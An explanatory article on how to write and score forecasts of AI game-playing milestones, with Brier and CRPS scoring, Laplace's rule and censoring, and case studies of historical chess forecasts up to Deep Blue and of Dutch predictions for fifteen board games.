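# Forecasting when AI will reach game-playing milestones, and what past predictions teach about calibration

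## How a completion-date forecast is written and scored

A completion-date forecast predicts when something will first happen. In artificial intelligence, many of these forecasts concern games. Since the 1950s, people have predicted dates for machine victories, first in chess and later in Go, Atari games, StarCraft and poker. Games suit such forecasts because they have fixed rules, a clear result and usually a ranking of human players, so anyone can check the forecast afterwards. The methods for writing and checking these forecasts come mostly from weather forecasting and medical statistics, where people have long had to predict when a flood will arrive or how long a patient will live.

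### From a question to a curve

A typical question is "When will an AI first beat the best human at game X?" Suppose a forecaster answers "2032" in December 2026. This answer is hard to use because it doesn't show how uncertain the forecaster is. One forecaster may mean 2031 to 2033, and another may mean any time between 2027 and the middle of the century. If the victory comes in 2036, the first has made a serious mistake and the second has not, even though both gave the same year.

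The question also leaves details unspecified. The *milestone* is the achievement whose date is being forecast, and its *resolution criteria* are the written conditions that decide whether and when it counts as reached. For game X, they should name the human opponent or ranking, the number of games, the time limits and the judge. If the player is a language model, they should also cover its *harness*, the software that feeds it the game's state, stores its notes and passes on its moves, because a harness that gives the model a lot of help can do part of the playing.

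Loose criteria make a forecast hard to score, even for a careful forecaster. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) graded AI predictions he had published a year earlier. He had given a 60% chance to progress in StarCraft through deep learning (machine learning with large neural networks), and had added that he expected one of the top three programs in an annual tournament to use it. The best program that used deep learning came fourth. Researchers had made progress on parts of the game, so Brundage could have marked the forecast true on a looser reading. He marked it false, and regretted not having specified whether a top-three finish was required.

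Once the criteria are settled, the forecaster can replace her single year with a *cumulative forecast*, which gives the probability, for every future date, that someone will have reached the milestone by then. Plotted as a curve, these probabilities start near zero and never fall. The *median date* is when the probability reaches 50%.

Nobody can state a probability for every date, so in practice forecasters give three points and use a formula to fill in the rest. Say our forecaster gives a 10% chance of completion by December 2027, 50% by December 2032 and 90% by December 2046. The crudest method joins these points with straight lines. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) instead fitted a gamma curve, a smooth curve with two adjustable numbers, to each respondent's three answers. They chose the numbers that minimized the sum of the squared gaps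 between the curve and the answers. In our example, a very simple gamma curve passes close to all three points. It gives 11% where she said 10%, and it also gives probabilities for dates she never mentioned, such as 25% by the middle of 2029 and 75% by the end of 2038.

Beyond the last point, the curve's shape depends more on the formula than on the forecaster. A gamma curve always climbs towards 100%, which implies that the milestone will eventually happen. Game milestones may never happen, because laboratories lose interest in games. A forecaster who takes this possibility seriously needs a curve that levels off below 100%.

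### Calibration, sharpness and the Brier score

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. When she forecasts dates, about a tenth of the milestones arrive before her 10% dates, half before her median dates, and four-fifths between her 10% and 90% dates. Because calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, a single milestone that arrives after its 90% date is evidence of poor calibration but not proof, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will see this happen one time in ten.

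Brundage counted eleven of his forecasts as resolved, which is about as few as can usefully be scored. Three of the five he had given a 60% probability came true, exactly matching that probability. Only one of the three he had given 70% came true, but with so few cases that could easily be bad luck.

Calibration alone is easy to achieve. Someone who knows that a fifth of announced milestones arrive on time can give every one of them a 20% chance and be well calibrated, but these forecasts don't help distinguish the milestones that will arrive on time from those that won't. They lack *sharpness*, the concentration of a forecast on few outcomes or a narrow range of dates. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) quotes the statistician Tilmann Gneiting and colleagues, who in 2007 described the goal as "maximizing the sharpness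 of the predictive distributions subject to calibration".

A score that combines the two is the *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For N yes-or-no forecasts with probabilities p and outcomes y (1 if the thing happened, 0 if not), it is the mean squared gap:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

A lower Brier score is better, zero is perfect, and always saying 50% gives a score of 0.25. Three of Brundage's forecasts show the arithmetic. He gave a 90% chance that no human would defeat the Go program AlphaGo in 2017, and none did, so that forecast scored (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. He gave a 60% chance of superhuman results in Labyrinth, a set of 3D test environments, and AI achieved them, for a score of (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. He gave a 70% chance of a superhuman score at the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, which AI did not achieve in time, for a score of (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. The mean of the three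 scores is 0.66 / 3 = 0.22.

That is also the score Brundage reported for his whole list. His sum has twelve terms because it includes a sub-prediction he had said he would leave out; without it the score is 0.21. Either way, he did slightly better than assigning 50% to every prediction. He also warned that some fields are harder to predict than others, and that a forecaster can lower any Brier score by adding easy questions, like his own 95% forecast that there would be no human-level AI by the end of 2017. It is therefore safe to compare people's scores only when they answered the same questions.

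The Brier score squares the gap between forecast and outcome because simply rewarding people for the probability they gave to what happened would encourage exaggeration. The forecasting website Metaculus illustrates this in its *Scores FAQ* with a die, which has a 1/6 chance of landing on six. Under the simple reward, a person who honestly says 17% scores 0.72 on average, while one who says 5% scores 0.80. Under the Brier score, the honest forecast does better, with an expected penalty of 0.139 compared with 0.153. Statisticians call a score like this *proper* because forecasters expect to do best by stating what they believe.

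### Scoring a whole curve

The Brier score needs a yes or a no, and a cumulative forecast contains one such question for every date: will the milestone have been reached by then? The *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS, is the Brier score of all these questions added together, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, explain. If F(s) is the forecast probability for date s, and H(s) is 0 for dates before the milestone happened and 1 from that date on, then

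CRPS = ∫ (F(s) − H(s))² ds

The result is in units of time. For a forecaster who names a single date with no spread, it is the size of the miss. Suppose someone reaches the milestone in game X in December 2036. A single-date forecast of December 2032 scores 4 years, while the curve above scores about 2.5. If the milestone had come in December 2032, the single date would have scored 0 and the curve 1.7. Including a spread therefore worsens the score when the central guess is right but improves it when the guess is far off. If the curve describes the uncertainty accurately, it will score 4.3 years on average, compared with 6 for the single date.

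The other common choice is the *logarithmic score*, the negative logarithm of the probability density that the forecaster placed on the actual date. Only the density at that date matters, so a forecaster who put almost none there scores very badly. Metaculus bases its scoring on the logarithm but reverses the sign, so higher scores are better. In its example for yes-or-no questions, moving from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.009 to the score if the forecaster is right and subtracts 2.3 if she is wrong. To keep date questions from producing extreme scores, the site adds a small uniform density to every forecast.

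Both scores are proper, but they can rank imperfect forecasters differently. In *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) simulated 10,000 products whose time to failure was the sum of three random durations, averaging three, two and one months. Five hypothetical forecasters with different knowledge of those durations predicted each failure date.

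| What the forecaster knows and assumes | CRPS (months) | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Only the general pattern of failures | 1.374 | 2.275 |
| The first part | 0.949 | 1.858 |
| The first two parts | 0.495 | 0.992 |
| The first two parts, but assumes the last is half as long as it is | 0.576 | 1.290 |
| The first two parts, but assumes the last is three times as long as it is | 1.001 | 1.429 |

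The forecaster in the top row is perfectly calibrated but comes last on both scores, because she gives the same wide curve every time. The one who expects failures too early is miscalibrated and still beats her easily, so good information can outweigh a moderate bias. The forecaster in the bottom row, who expects failures much too late, does worse than the one in the second row on CRPS but better on the logarithmic score. A ranking of forecasters therefore depends partly on the score used, and it is better to choose the score before seeing the results.

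### Hazard rates and Laplace's rule

A cumulative forecast also implies a *hazard rate*, which is the chance that someone reaches the milestone in the next period, given that nobody has yet. The curve for game X rises from 50% in December 2032 to 55.5% a year later. That increase is 5.5 of the remaining 50 points, so the hazard rate for that year is 11%, as it is for every other year on this curve.

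A forecaster can use the hazard rate to update her forecast when nothing happens. Suppose December 2030 arrives without a victory. If the hazard rate is constant, the median wait is still six years, so her median date moves from 2032 to 2036. Her view of the game hasn't changed, but the earlier dates have been ruled out. A forecaster who keeps the same median date as the years pass is implying that the hazard rate has risen, which may well be true if programs are improving.

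Where does a number like 11% come from? One source is a *base rate*, meaning how often, or how quickly, people reached similar milestones in the past. The cases someone treats as similar enough to count form the *reference class*, and its choice is a matter of judgement. When the record is short, or contains no successes at all, forecasters often turn to *Laplace's rule of succession*. After s successes in n trials, the rule sets the probability of success on the next trial at

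(s + 1) / (n + 2)

If a machine has played the champion of game X once a year for ten years and lost every time, the rule gives it a (0 + 1) / (10 + 2), or about 8%, chance of winning the eleventh match. Adding 1 to the numerator and 2 to the denominator counts one imaginary win and one imaginary loss, which keeps the estimate from being zero just because the machine has never won.

The imaginary success strongly affects the forecast when there is little real evidence. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson applied the rule to artificial general intelligence, a program able to do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Counting 64 years of failure from 1956, he got a probability of 1/66 for the following year and 20% for the following sixteen years. He rejected the calculation because the same rule would have given researchers in 1956 a 50% chance of success in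 their first year and 91% in their first ten. He instead started from a much lower first-year probability, which he chose by looking at how long other ambitious research projects took.

A second defect is that the forecast depends on the length of a trial. After ten years without success, the rule gives a 52% chance of ten more such years if each trial lasts a year, but 67% if each trial lasts a decade. Sevilla and Erdil (2022) removed this problem in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* by working in continuous time. In their version, after T years without a success, the chance of t further years without one is 1 / (1 + t/T), which gives 50% in this example whatever the unit of time.

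Even with this repair, the rule treats a machine that narrowly lost every match the same as one that lost badly. *Trend extrapolation* takes into account how close the machine came. The forecaster extends a measured series, such as a rating or a score, to the date when it crosses the milestone. For games with long rating histories, this is usually the more natural starting point, with the base rate as a check.

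### Error ratios and open forecasts

Most historical predictions give only a single year, with no probabilities to put into a Brier score or a CRPS. The simplest measure for them is the *error ratio*, the actual wait divided by the forecast wait. If someone in 2026 forecasts 2032 and the milestone comes in 2029, the ratio is 3/6, or 0.5. If it comes in 2038, the ratio is 2. A value above 1 means the milestone came later than predicted. The ratio treats a three-year delay on a five-year forecast the same as a thirty-year delay on a fifty-year forecast. The ordinary mean of several ratios can mislead, because 0.5 and 2 are equal errors in opposite directions but average 1.25. The median, or an average of the logarithms, avoids this.

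Many forecasts have no ratio yet. An *open forecast* is one whose milestone nobody has reached, so only a minimum for its error is known. Studying only the finished cases is a mistake because it can leave out the slowest milestones. Suppose that in December 2016 someone forecast five milestones, each with a wait of ten years. Ten years later, three have happened, after four, six and eight years, and two are open. The finished cases have ratios of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Judging by these alone, milestones take 60% of the forecast time on average, and the forecaster looks far too pessimistic about AI progress. But the open cases must end up with ratios above 1. If they eventually take fifteen and thirty years, the average over all five is 1.26, which means she was too optimistic on the whole.

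Medical statisticians face the same difficulty when a study ends while some patients are still alive. They call these patients *censored* and count each one for as long as they were observed. *Survival analysis (Kaplan-Meier curves)* gives an example with ten patients. One of the ten has the event in the first interval, one of the seven still under observation has it in the second, and one of the remaining five has it in the third. Multiplying the chances of avoiding the event in each interval (9/10 × 6/7 × 4/5) gives a 62% chance of still being free of it after 36 months. Counting only the three patients who had the event would wrongly suggest that everyone has it within that time.

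Yes-or-no questions with a deadline have the same bias, but it is harder to see. "Will an AI win by 2030?" can resolve as yes at any time but as no only in 2030, so a list of the questions resolved by 2028 will contain too many yeses. Brundage gave a 50% chance that a program would beat a professional StarCraft player by the end of 2018. His January 2018 review left that forecast out of his score because it was too soon to resolve. Metaculus averages scores over a question's whole planned life and, if the answer comes early, counts the remaining days as zeros. Without this rule, forecasters could raise their score by starting near 100% and gradually lowering their forecast.

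*Countdown Regression* (2018) introduced a neater solution for full curves, a version of the CRPS that, for an open case, counts only the probability the forecaster placed on dates already past. If nobody has won at game X by December 2036, the curve above will have a penalty of 2.0 years and the bare answer "December 2032" a penalty of 4 years, and neither penalty can shrink later. Taggart and colleagues found that when every forecast has the same cut-off date, medians and other percentile dates can still be scored soundly, but average dates cannot, because an average depends on how late the latest outcomes are, which the cut-off hides. The same is true of the five milestones above, whose median ratio is already fixed at 0.8 but whose average will be unknown until the last one is reached.

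According to *Survival Analysis Part I*, medical researchers who use survival analysis usually assume that patients they lose track of have the same prospects as those who stay under observation. The equivalent assumption can fail for games. A milestone may stay open because it is hard, or because the laboratories best placed to reach it have moved on to something else.

Scoring a forecast depends on whether it predicts when a milestone will be *feasible* or when it will be *demonstrated*. A milestone is feasible when a lab could reach it within a year if it chose to, and demonstrated when someone has publicly done it. Grace and colleagues asked researchers when their milestones would become feasible. A demonstration proves that a milestone is feasible, but it may have been feasible for some time. The lack of a demonstration is little evidence that a milestone is infeasible unless somebody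 has seriously tried to reach it. Dividing the wait for a public victory by the forecast wait for feasibility can therefore only overstate the error ratio. If nobody is trying to win a game, the overstatement grows every year after winning becomes feasible.

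## Chess from 1957 to 1997

Chess has the longest record of dated forecasts of any game. Programmers kept challenging strong players for decades, so milestones were demonstrated soon after they became feasible. The record ends on 11 May 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½–2½ in a six-game match (Hoekenga, *Mind over Machine*, 2007). The waits below are measured from the forecast to that match, unless the forecast concerned something else.

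### Simon and Newell's ten years

On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the first AI researchers, gave a talk at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had prepared it with the computer scientist Allen Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). In the talk, Simon made four predictions for the next ten years, including that a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition".

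*1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived* (Conversable Economist, 2020) reprints the passage in which Simon and Newell gave their reasons. They cited a computer that played a fair game of checkers, several that could play rudimentary chess, one that designed small electric motors and one that composed music. They also cited the speed of research in the field, but the passage gives no measure of it.

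The wait was 39.5 years, for an error ratio of 39.5 / 10, or about 4. If anything, this ratio understates the error, because "within ten years" is a deadline and the forecasters' median date was presumably before 1967.

The ratio also depends on what counts as success. The international chess federation doesn't let machines compete for the world title, so on a strict reading Simon and Newell's escape clause applies and the forecast never resolves. Most people accept Deep Blue's win as the equivalent. Crocker (1997) disagreed in a mailing-list post that October, arguing that IBM had built the machine specifically to beat Kasparov and that it would probably have failed in the preliminary rounds of a real championship. The research group AI Impacts, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), pointed out that winning one match doesn't prove a higher rating. By its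 count, the best machine rating passed the best human rating only in 2006, which would raise the error ratio to 4.9. The encyclopedia entry *A Prediction Ahead of its Time* gives the forecast as beating a grandmaster, a much easier task that a computer achieved in 1988. That would lower the ratio to 3.1.

The mathematician Richard Bellman objected almost at once. According to Simon and Newell's reply to him (1958, *Letter to the Editor—Reply*), he thought the predictions incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist. Simon never changed his mind. In an email exchange (Rapaport and Simon, 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*), he called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology", which is hard to defend for the chess date, and wrote that in the equivalent position he would make them again.

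### Levy's bet

The ten-year figure came up again in August 1968, at an AI conference in Edinburgh. David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, beat the Stanford professor John McCarthy in a friendly game at a cocktail party. McCarthy said that a program would beat Levy within ten years. Levy offered to bet £500 against this, and their host, Donald Michie, took on half of McCarthy's stake, as Levy and Newborn (1982) recount in *The Levy Bet*. Levy was earning £895 a year at the time, according to *The History of Computer Chess Part 5 Levy's Bet*. Two more researchers, Seymour Papert and Ed Kozdrowicki, later joined the bet against Levy, raising the total to £1,250.

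For most of the decade no program was good enough to make a match worthwhile. Levy played the deciding match in Toronto in August and September 1978 against Chess 4.7, the strongest program of the day, and won 3½–1½, according to The Chesspedia's *Levy David Neil Lawrence (14.03.1945)*. He lost one game, the first that a master had lost to a computer under tournament conditions. In a letter from the following February, reproduced in Chess Programming Wiki's *David Levy*, he wrote that Michie, McCarthy and Papert had paid promptly, but that Kozdrowicki had not paid and wasn't responding to his calls and letters.

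McCarthy predicted in 1968 that a machine would beat Levy within 10 years. Deep Thought did so in 1989, winning 4–0, so the forecast should be measured against that match rather than Deep Blue's 1997 win. The wait was 21 years, which gives an error ratio of 2.1.

Levy's own forecasts had mixed success. In a 1973 passage quoted in a book description on PaperBackSwap, he wrote that he would win the bet and would still win if it ran for another ten years. He was right by about a year. He also speculated that no program would become an International Master, the rank below grandmaster, before 2000, and that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 24 years later. Levy was doubtful because there had been no conceptual progress in more than two decades. This was a fair description of the field, but programs were able to improve enormously without much conceptual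 progress.

By 1978 Levy was more cautious and renewed the bet for only five years. His business partner told the Star Tribune that Levy hadn't offered ten because his company sold chess programs that would soon be able to beat him.

### How speed became playing strength

A chess program looks ahead by listing its possible moves, then the opponent's replies, then its own replies to those. Each turn by one player is a *ply*. At the end of each sequence of moves, the program scores the position, mostly by counting pieces and checking features such as control of the centre. It then works backwards from these scores to pick a move, assuming both sides choose their best moves.

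Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990) explained in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* how this search depends on hardware. They had built Deep Thought as graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University, and three of them had gone to IBM to design its successor, which became Deep Blue. A typical position offers about 38 moves, so each extra ply multiplies the work by about 38. Alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines a sensible opponent would never allow, reduces this factor to about six. In the 1970s programmers discovered that each extra ply added about 200 points to a program's rating.

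These are Elo ratings, in which the gap D between two players predicts the share of points the stronger one will score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A 200-point advantage means an expected score of 76%. Since one ply costs six times the speed and brings 200 points, the value of doubling a computer's speed is

200 × log 2 / log 6 ≈ 77 points

Programmers could therefore make a chess program stronger without changing it, by running it on a faster machine. As long as computers kept getting faster at a steady rate, ratings would climb steadily too.

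| Year | Program | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Probably Alex Bernstein's program | about 800 |
| 1966 | MacHack-6 | about 1500 |
| 1976 | Chess 4.5 | about 1800 |
| 1979 | A later version of Chess 4.5 | 2000 |
| 1983 | Belle | 2200 |
| 1990 | Deep Thought | 2552 |

The last three figures come from Hsu and colleagues, who also put MacHack-6 at the level of an average tournament player, about 1500. The 1976 figure is the programmers' own estimate, as Frey reports in *CHESS 4.5 and CHESS 4.6*. The 1957 figure is the least reliable because it comes from a chart in Moravec (1998), *Robot*, and AI Impacts could not find the chart's source for it. Even the later ratings are approximate. For example, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Look Back Cray Blitz* puts Belle at 2250 in 1983.

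### Extending the line from 1990

Suppose a forecaster had this table in the summer of 1990. From 1979 to 1983 the best rating rose by 200 points in four years, or 50 a year. From 1983 to 1990 it rose by 352 points in seven years, which is again 50 a year. For the target she could use Kasparov's record. Hsu and colleagues wrote that a machine rated 3400 would be 500 points above it, so on their scale the record was about 2900. The remaining gap and the wait are then

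2900 − 2552 = 348 points

348 / 50 ≈ 7 years

Her forecast would be the summer of 1997, and Deep Blue won in May of that year.

This accuracy is partly luck. If she had started the series in 1966, she would have found a rate of about 44 points a year and predicted 1998. A rate of 40 points a year gives early 1999, and 60 gives the spring of 1996. An equal rating would also give the machine only an even chance in a match, which somebody still had to arrange. A sensible forecast from these numbers would have had its median in 1997 or 1998 and a spread of several years on each side, and it would still have been excellent.

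Hsu and colleagues based their forecast on hardware speed. They expected their next machine to examine a billion positions a second, more than a thousand times as many as Deep Thought. A thousandfold increase adds 3.9 plies, or about 770 rating points. Adding that to Deep Thought's recent performance of just over 2600 gives their projected rating of 3400. They thought speed alone would make the machine a serious challenger, and that with other planned improvements it would win, "perhaps as soon as 1992".

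The hardware arrived late and was slower than planned. In 1997 Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, eight doublings up from Deep Thought's 750,000. Each doubling also seems to have added less playing strength than earlier ones had. Robinson (1995) extended the results of experiments by Ken Thompson, one of Belle's designers, and estimated that above a rating of 2500 a doubling added only about 40 points.

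Deep Blue's score of 3.5 out of 6 against Kasparov fits a gain of 40 rating points per doubling better than a gain of 77. At 40 points, Deep Blue would have been rated about 2920 and should have scored 3.2. At 77 points, it would have been rated about 3220 and should have scored 5.2. Six games are too few to prove much, but Levy (1997) came to a similar view of Deep Blue's strength after the match, placing it among the world's top four players with Kasparov, Anatoly Karpov and Viswanathan Anand.

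The milestone would also have come later if IBM had not paid for special-purpose chips. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* tracks the best programs on ordinary computers, which were rated 1631 in 1984 and had passed human level by 2005. A forecaster extending a trend therefore has to decide whether to include machines with special-purpose chips.

### Forecasts from 1982 to 1993

By the early 1980s, people in computer chess could see programs improving, and many of them predicted when programs would reach milestones. The table compares their forecasts with Simon and Newell's. Where a forecaster gave only a calendar year, the wait is the difference between the two years.

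| Made | Forecaster | Forecast | Forecast wait (years) | Actual wait (years) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon and Newell | within 10 years | 10 | 39.5 | 4.0 |
| 1982 | Monty Newborn | within 5 years | 5 | 15 | 3.0 |
| 1982 | Michael Valvo | 10 years | 10 | 15 | 1.5 |
| 1982 | Dan and Kathe Spracklen | 15 years | 15 | 15 | 1.0 |
| 1982 | Ken Thompson | more than 20 years | over 20 | 15 | under 0.75 |
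| 1986 | David Levy | 1994 | 8 | 11 | 1.4 |
| 1989 | Hans Berliner | within 3 years | 3 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| 1989 | Median of 43 experts | about 2000 | 11 | 8 | 0.7 |
| 1989 | David Levy | 2014 | 25 | 8 | 0.3 |
| 1990 | Jim Adams | within 4 years | 4 | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| 1990 | Ray Kurzweil | 1998 | 8 | 7 | 0.9 |
| 1990 | Deep Thought team | perhaps as soon as 1992 | 2 | 7 | 3.5 |
| 1993 | Robert Hyatt | 2010–2020 | 17–27 | 4 | about 0.2 |

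The four forecasts from 1982 come from people at that year's North American Computer Chess Championship and range from five years to never. The Spracklens, who wrote the popular home-computer program Sargon, were exactly right, but with forecasts that varied so widely, one was likely to be right.

Levy's 1986 date and the 1989 survey come from a book Levy wrote with the computer scientist Monty Newborn. Jay Whitley summarized both in *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (1993), a discussion on Usenet, an early network of internet forums. Matthew Phelps and others added their own dates there. Levy had extended the ratings of programs from 1967 to 1985 and arrived at 1994. The 1989 survey covered 43 computer scientists and strong players at the World Computer Chess Championship. Their mean answer was 2005, excluding those who answered "never". Levy's own answer was 2014, which was 20 years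 later than his extrapolation and much further from the actual date of 1997.

Kurzweil, an American inventor, used the same method as Levy. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), he expected a computer to beat the champion by the end of the decade. He estimated that machines were gaining about 45 rating points a year while the best humans barely improved, which implied that machines would overtake them in 1998.

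People who built chess machines tended to name earlier dates. Berliner, who led the Hitech project at Carnegie Mellon, gave his three-year forecast in *'Deep Thought' in chess*, a February 1989 newspaper article in the Papers Past archive. The article mistakenly put him in charge of Deep Thought. Adams, of the Association for Computing Machinery, appeared a year later in COMPUTE!'s *Deep Thought* (1990). The Deep Thought team's ratio of 3.5 looks almost as bad as Simon and Newell's, but the team missed by only five years and Simon and Newell by nearly thirty. The ratio is also a little unfair to the team, since "perhaps as soon as" describes an early possibility. Feng-hsiung Hsu, the team's leader, had answered 1994 in the survey, for a ratio of 1.6.

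Kasparov erred in the other direction. At a press conference in January 1988, someone asked him whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000, and he replied, "No way." Ten months later Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen in a tournament in California. Kasparov's answer implied a wait of at least twelve years, so his error ratio was below 0.1. By 1990 he accepted that a machine searching a billion positions a second might beat most grandmasters, but told Hsu and colleagues, "But not Karpov and me!"

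Hyatt's revision is more surprising, because he co-wrote Cray Blitz, a former computer world champion. He had answered 2000 in the survey, but by March 1993 he had moved his date to the 2010s because he had spent a couple of years on a problem he couldn't solve. His program couldn't tell whether a pawn with no enemy pawns in its way and no friendly pawns beside it would win or lose the game. He thought searches were already deep enough, and that machines needed much better chess knowledge to beat players like Kasparov. He was right about the weakness, but a program can win despite a serious weakness, and the rating trend already included the effect of such weaknesses on results.

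The same discussion showed that the survey question was ambiguous, because it asked when a program would "defeat" the champion. Don Wedding asked whether this meant a game or a match, and predicted 1996 for a game and 2020 for a match. Kasparov lost his first tournament-speed game to Deep Blue in February 1996, as Wedding had predicted, but he lost a match to it only fifteen months later. Paul Rubin answered "never" for the match because he thought no champion would agree to play once machines were clearly getting stronger. The question's wording allowed this answer, which was a forecast of champions' behaviour more than of programs' strength.

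### Overconfidence or a missing trend

Simon and Newell could not have made the 1990 calculation. The first complete chess program dates from about 1957, so they had at most one data point, and no one established the link between search depth and rating until more than a decade later. They also expected progress to come from a different source, heuristics, as their title indicates. Heuristics are rules of thumb that let a program ignore most possibilities, as a human player does.

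Moravec later credited chess programs' rise to world-champion level to a handful of good ideas and "especially a ten-millionfold increase" in the number of move sequences that machines could explore. That is about 23 doublings, or one every 20 months over the 39.5 years to 1997. Doing it in ten years would have required search speed to double every five months. A forecaster who knew how large an increase was needed could have rejected the ten-year date, but in 1957 nobody knew.

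This and the sceptics' errors both support the view that the forecast failed for lack of a trend to extend. If enthusiasm for AI had been the whole problem, the sceptics should have done well. Levy's remark about science fiction dates from 1973, before the usefulness of deeper search was widely understood. In 1976 Eliot Hearst, a psychologist and strong player, wrote that a current program could beat a master only through a freak blunder, perhaps by a drunk master playing fifty games at once. Two years later, Levy lost his game to Chess 4.7. By contrast, Levy in 1986 and Kurzweil in 1990 both extended the ratings, and their error ratios were 1.4 and 0.9.

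There is also a good case that these forecasters were overconfident. Simon and Newell gave a short deadline with no range around it, based on programs that barely played chess, and Bellman objected within months. McCarthy gave the same ten-year forecast in 1968, when their deadline had already passed. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) found similar optimism about AI in general among some of the field's other founders. In 1989 and 1990, the machine builders still predicted dates that were much too early, even though they had twenty years of ratings to look at.

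The lack of a trend seems the better explanation for why Simon and Newell's date missed by so much, but it doesn't explain why they were so definite. Someone with no trend can still give a wide cumulative forecast, and Simon and Newell would have looked much better if they had. Suppose they had given ten years as their median and assumed a constant hazard rate. The chance of still having no computer champion after 39.5 years would then have been 0.5^3.95, or about 6%. That would be a poor result for a forecaster but not an absurd one. It is even weaker evidence of bad forecasting when people remember the forecast because it failed.

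## Board games forecast as a set, and the Arimaa prize

Computer scientists in the Netherlands made two lists of forecasts, ten years apart. Each list gave the level they expected programs to reach in fifteen games by a given year. They made each set of forecasts together, before the outcomes were known, so the lists are a fairer test than one famous failure.

### Two lists of fifteen games

The first list concerned the games of the Computer Olympiad, an event at which programs play each other. Victor Allis, his doctoral supervisor Jaap van den Herik, and Herschberg predicted at the second Olympiad, in August 1990, how well programs would play in 2000, and published the list in *Which games will survive?* (1991). Allis reprinted the list and reviewed it at the halfway point in *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence* (1994). Van den Herik, Jos Uiterwijk and Jack van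 Rijswijck made the second list in 2000, for 2010, and published it in *Games solved: Now and in the future* (2002). *Two-Player Perfect Information Games* (2024), by Tsan-sheng Hsu, reproduces both lists. Hsu is a computer scientist in Taiwan, not the Hsu who built Deep Thought.

Both lists use five levels. A game is *Solved* when someone has worked out its result under perfect play and found a strategy that achieves it. *Over Champion* programs are definitely better than the best human, and *World Champion* programs are about equal to the best human. *Grand Master* programs beat most human players, and *Amateur* programs are weaker than that.

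| Level | Predicted in 1990 for 2000 | Predicted in 2000 for 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | connect-four, qubic, nine men's morris, go-moku, awari | awari, Othello, checkers |
| Over Champion | checkers, renju, Othello, Scrabble, backgammon | chess, draughts, Scrabble, backgammon, Lines of Action |
| World Champion | chess, draughts | 9×9 Go, Chinese chess, Hex, Amazons |
| Grand Master | Chinese chess, bridge | bridge, shogi |
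| Amateur | Go | Go |

Here, checkers means the game played on an 8×8 board, and draughts means its relative played on a 10×10 board. Qubic is tic-tac-toe in a 4×4×4 cube. Go-moku is five-in-a-row, and renju is the same game with some moves forbidden to the first player. Awari is an African game of sowing and capturing seeds.

### The score

The evidence is good enough to place 21 of the 30 forecasts, and 17 of those came out at the predicted level.

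| Outcome | Forecasts for 2000 | Forecasts for 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| At the predicted level | 9 | 8 |
| Above it | 1 | 0 |
| Below it | 2 | 1 |
| Hard to place | 3 | 6 |

The nine successes for 2000 were connect-four, qubic, nine men's morris, go-moku, checkers, Othello, Scrabble, chess and Go. Programs fell short of the forecasts for awari, which researchers solved only in 2002, and for bridge. Allis had already called the bridge forecast "somewhat optimistic" in 1994, when the best programs played at amateur level at most, and the second list forecast the same level for bridge in 2010.

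Renju exceeded its forecast level, Over Champion, but only when played without the opening restrictions that professionals use. Two researchers solved that version in 2000. Allis explained that the forecast had been a compromise between the two versions, and that in 1994 he would have put unrestricted renju under Solved and professional renju under Grand Master. The entry is hard to score because the forecasters didn't specify which version they meant.

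The forecasts for 2010 were right about awari, checkers, chess, Scrabble, backgammon, bridge, shogi and Go, and the clear failure was Othello. In the lecture *Games solved*, Hsu (2013) noted that in 2010 a shogi program beat a female professional and Go programs reached the first amateur dan, the lowest rank of strong amateurs.

The nine forecasts that are hard to judge are draughts, Chinese chess and backgammon for 2000, and draughts, Chinese chess, 9×9 Go, Hex, Amazons and Lines of Action for 2010. Programs in these games had played few long matches against the best humans, so their exact level is a matter of opinion. TD-Gammon, for example, had lost at backgammon to a former world champion by 40 points to 39, which makes it roughly his equal but not definitely better. The forecasters were right on 17 of 30 forecasts (57%) if all nine are counted as wrong, and on 26 (87%) if all nine are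 counted as right.

Some of the successful forecasts were easy. Researchers had already solved connect-four by 1990 and qubic in 1980, though the forecasters didn't know about qubic when they made the list. Go programs only had to remain at amateur level, and Othello programs had been playing at the world champion's level since 1980. The forecasts for nine men's morris, go-moku, checkers and chess are better evidence of skill, because programs in 1990 still had to improve to fulfil them. The forecasters did have an advantage with go-moku, since Allis himself led the work that solved it in 1992.

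### Checkers and Othello

For most games, the forecasters predicted how well programs would play. Solving a game is a different kind of milestone, and its difficulty depends partly on the number of possible positions. Tic-tac-toe illustrates how Allis estimated that number. Each of the nine squares can hold a cross, a nought or nothing, which gives 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements, but only 5,478 of them can occur in a real game.

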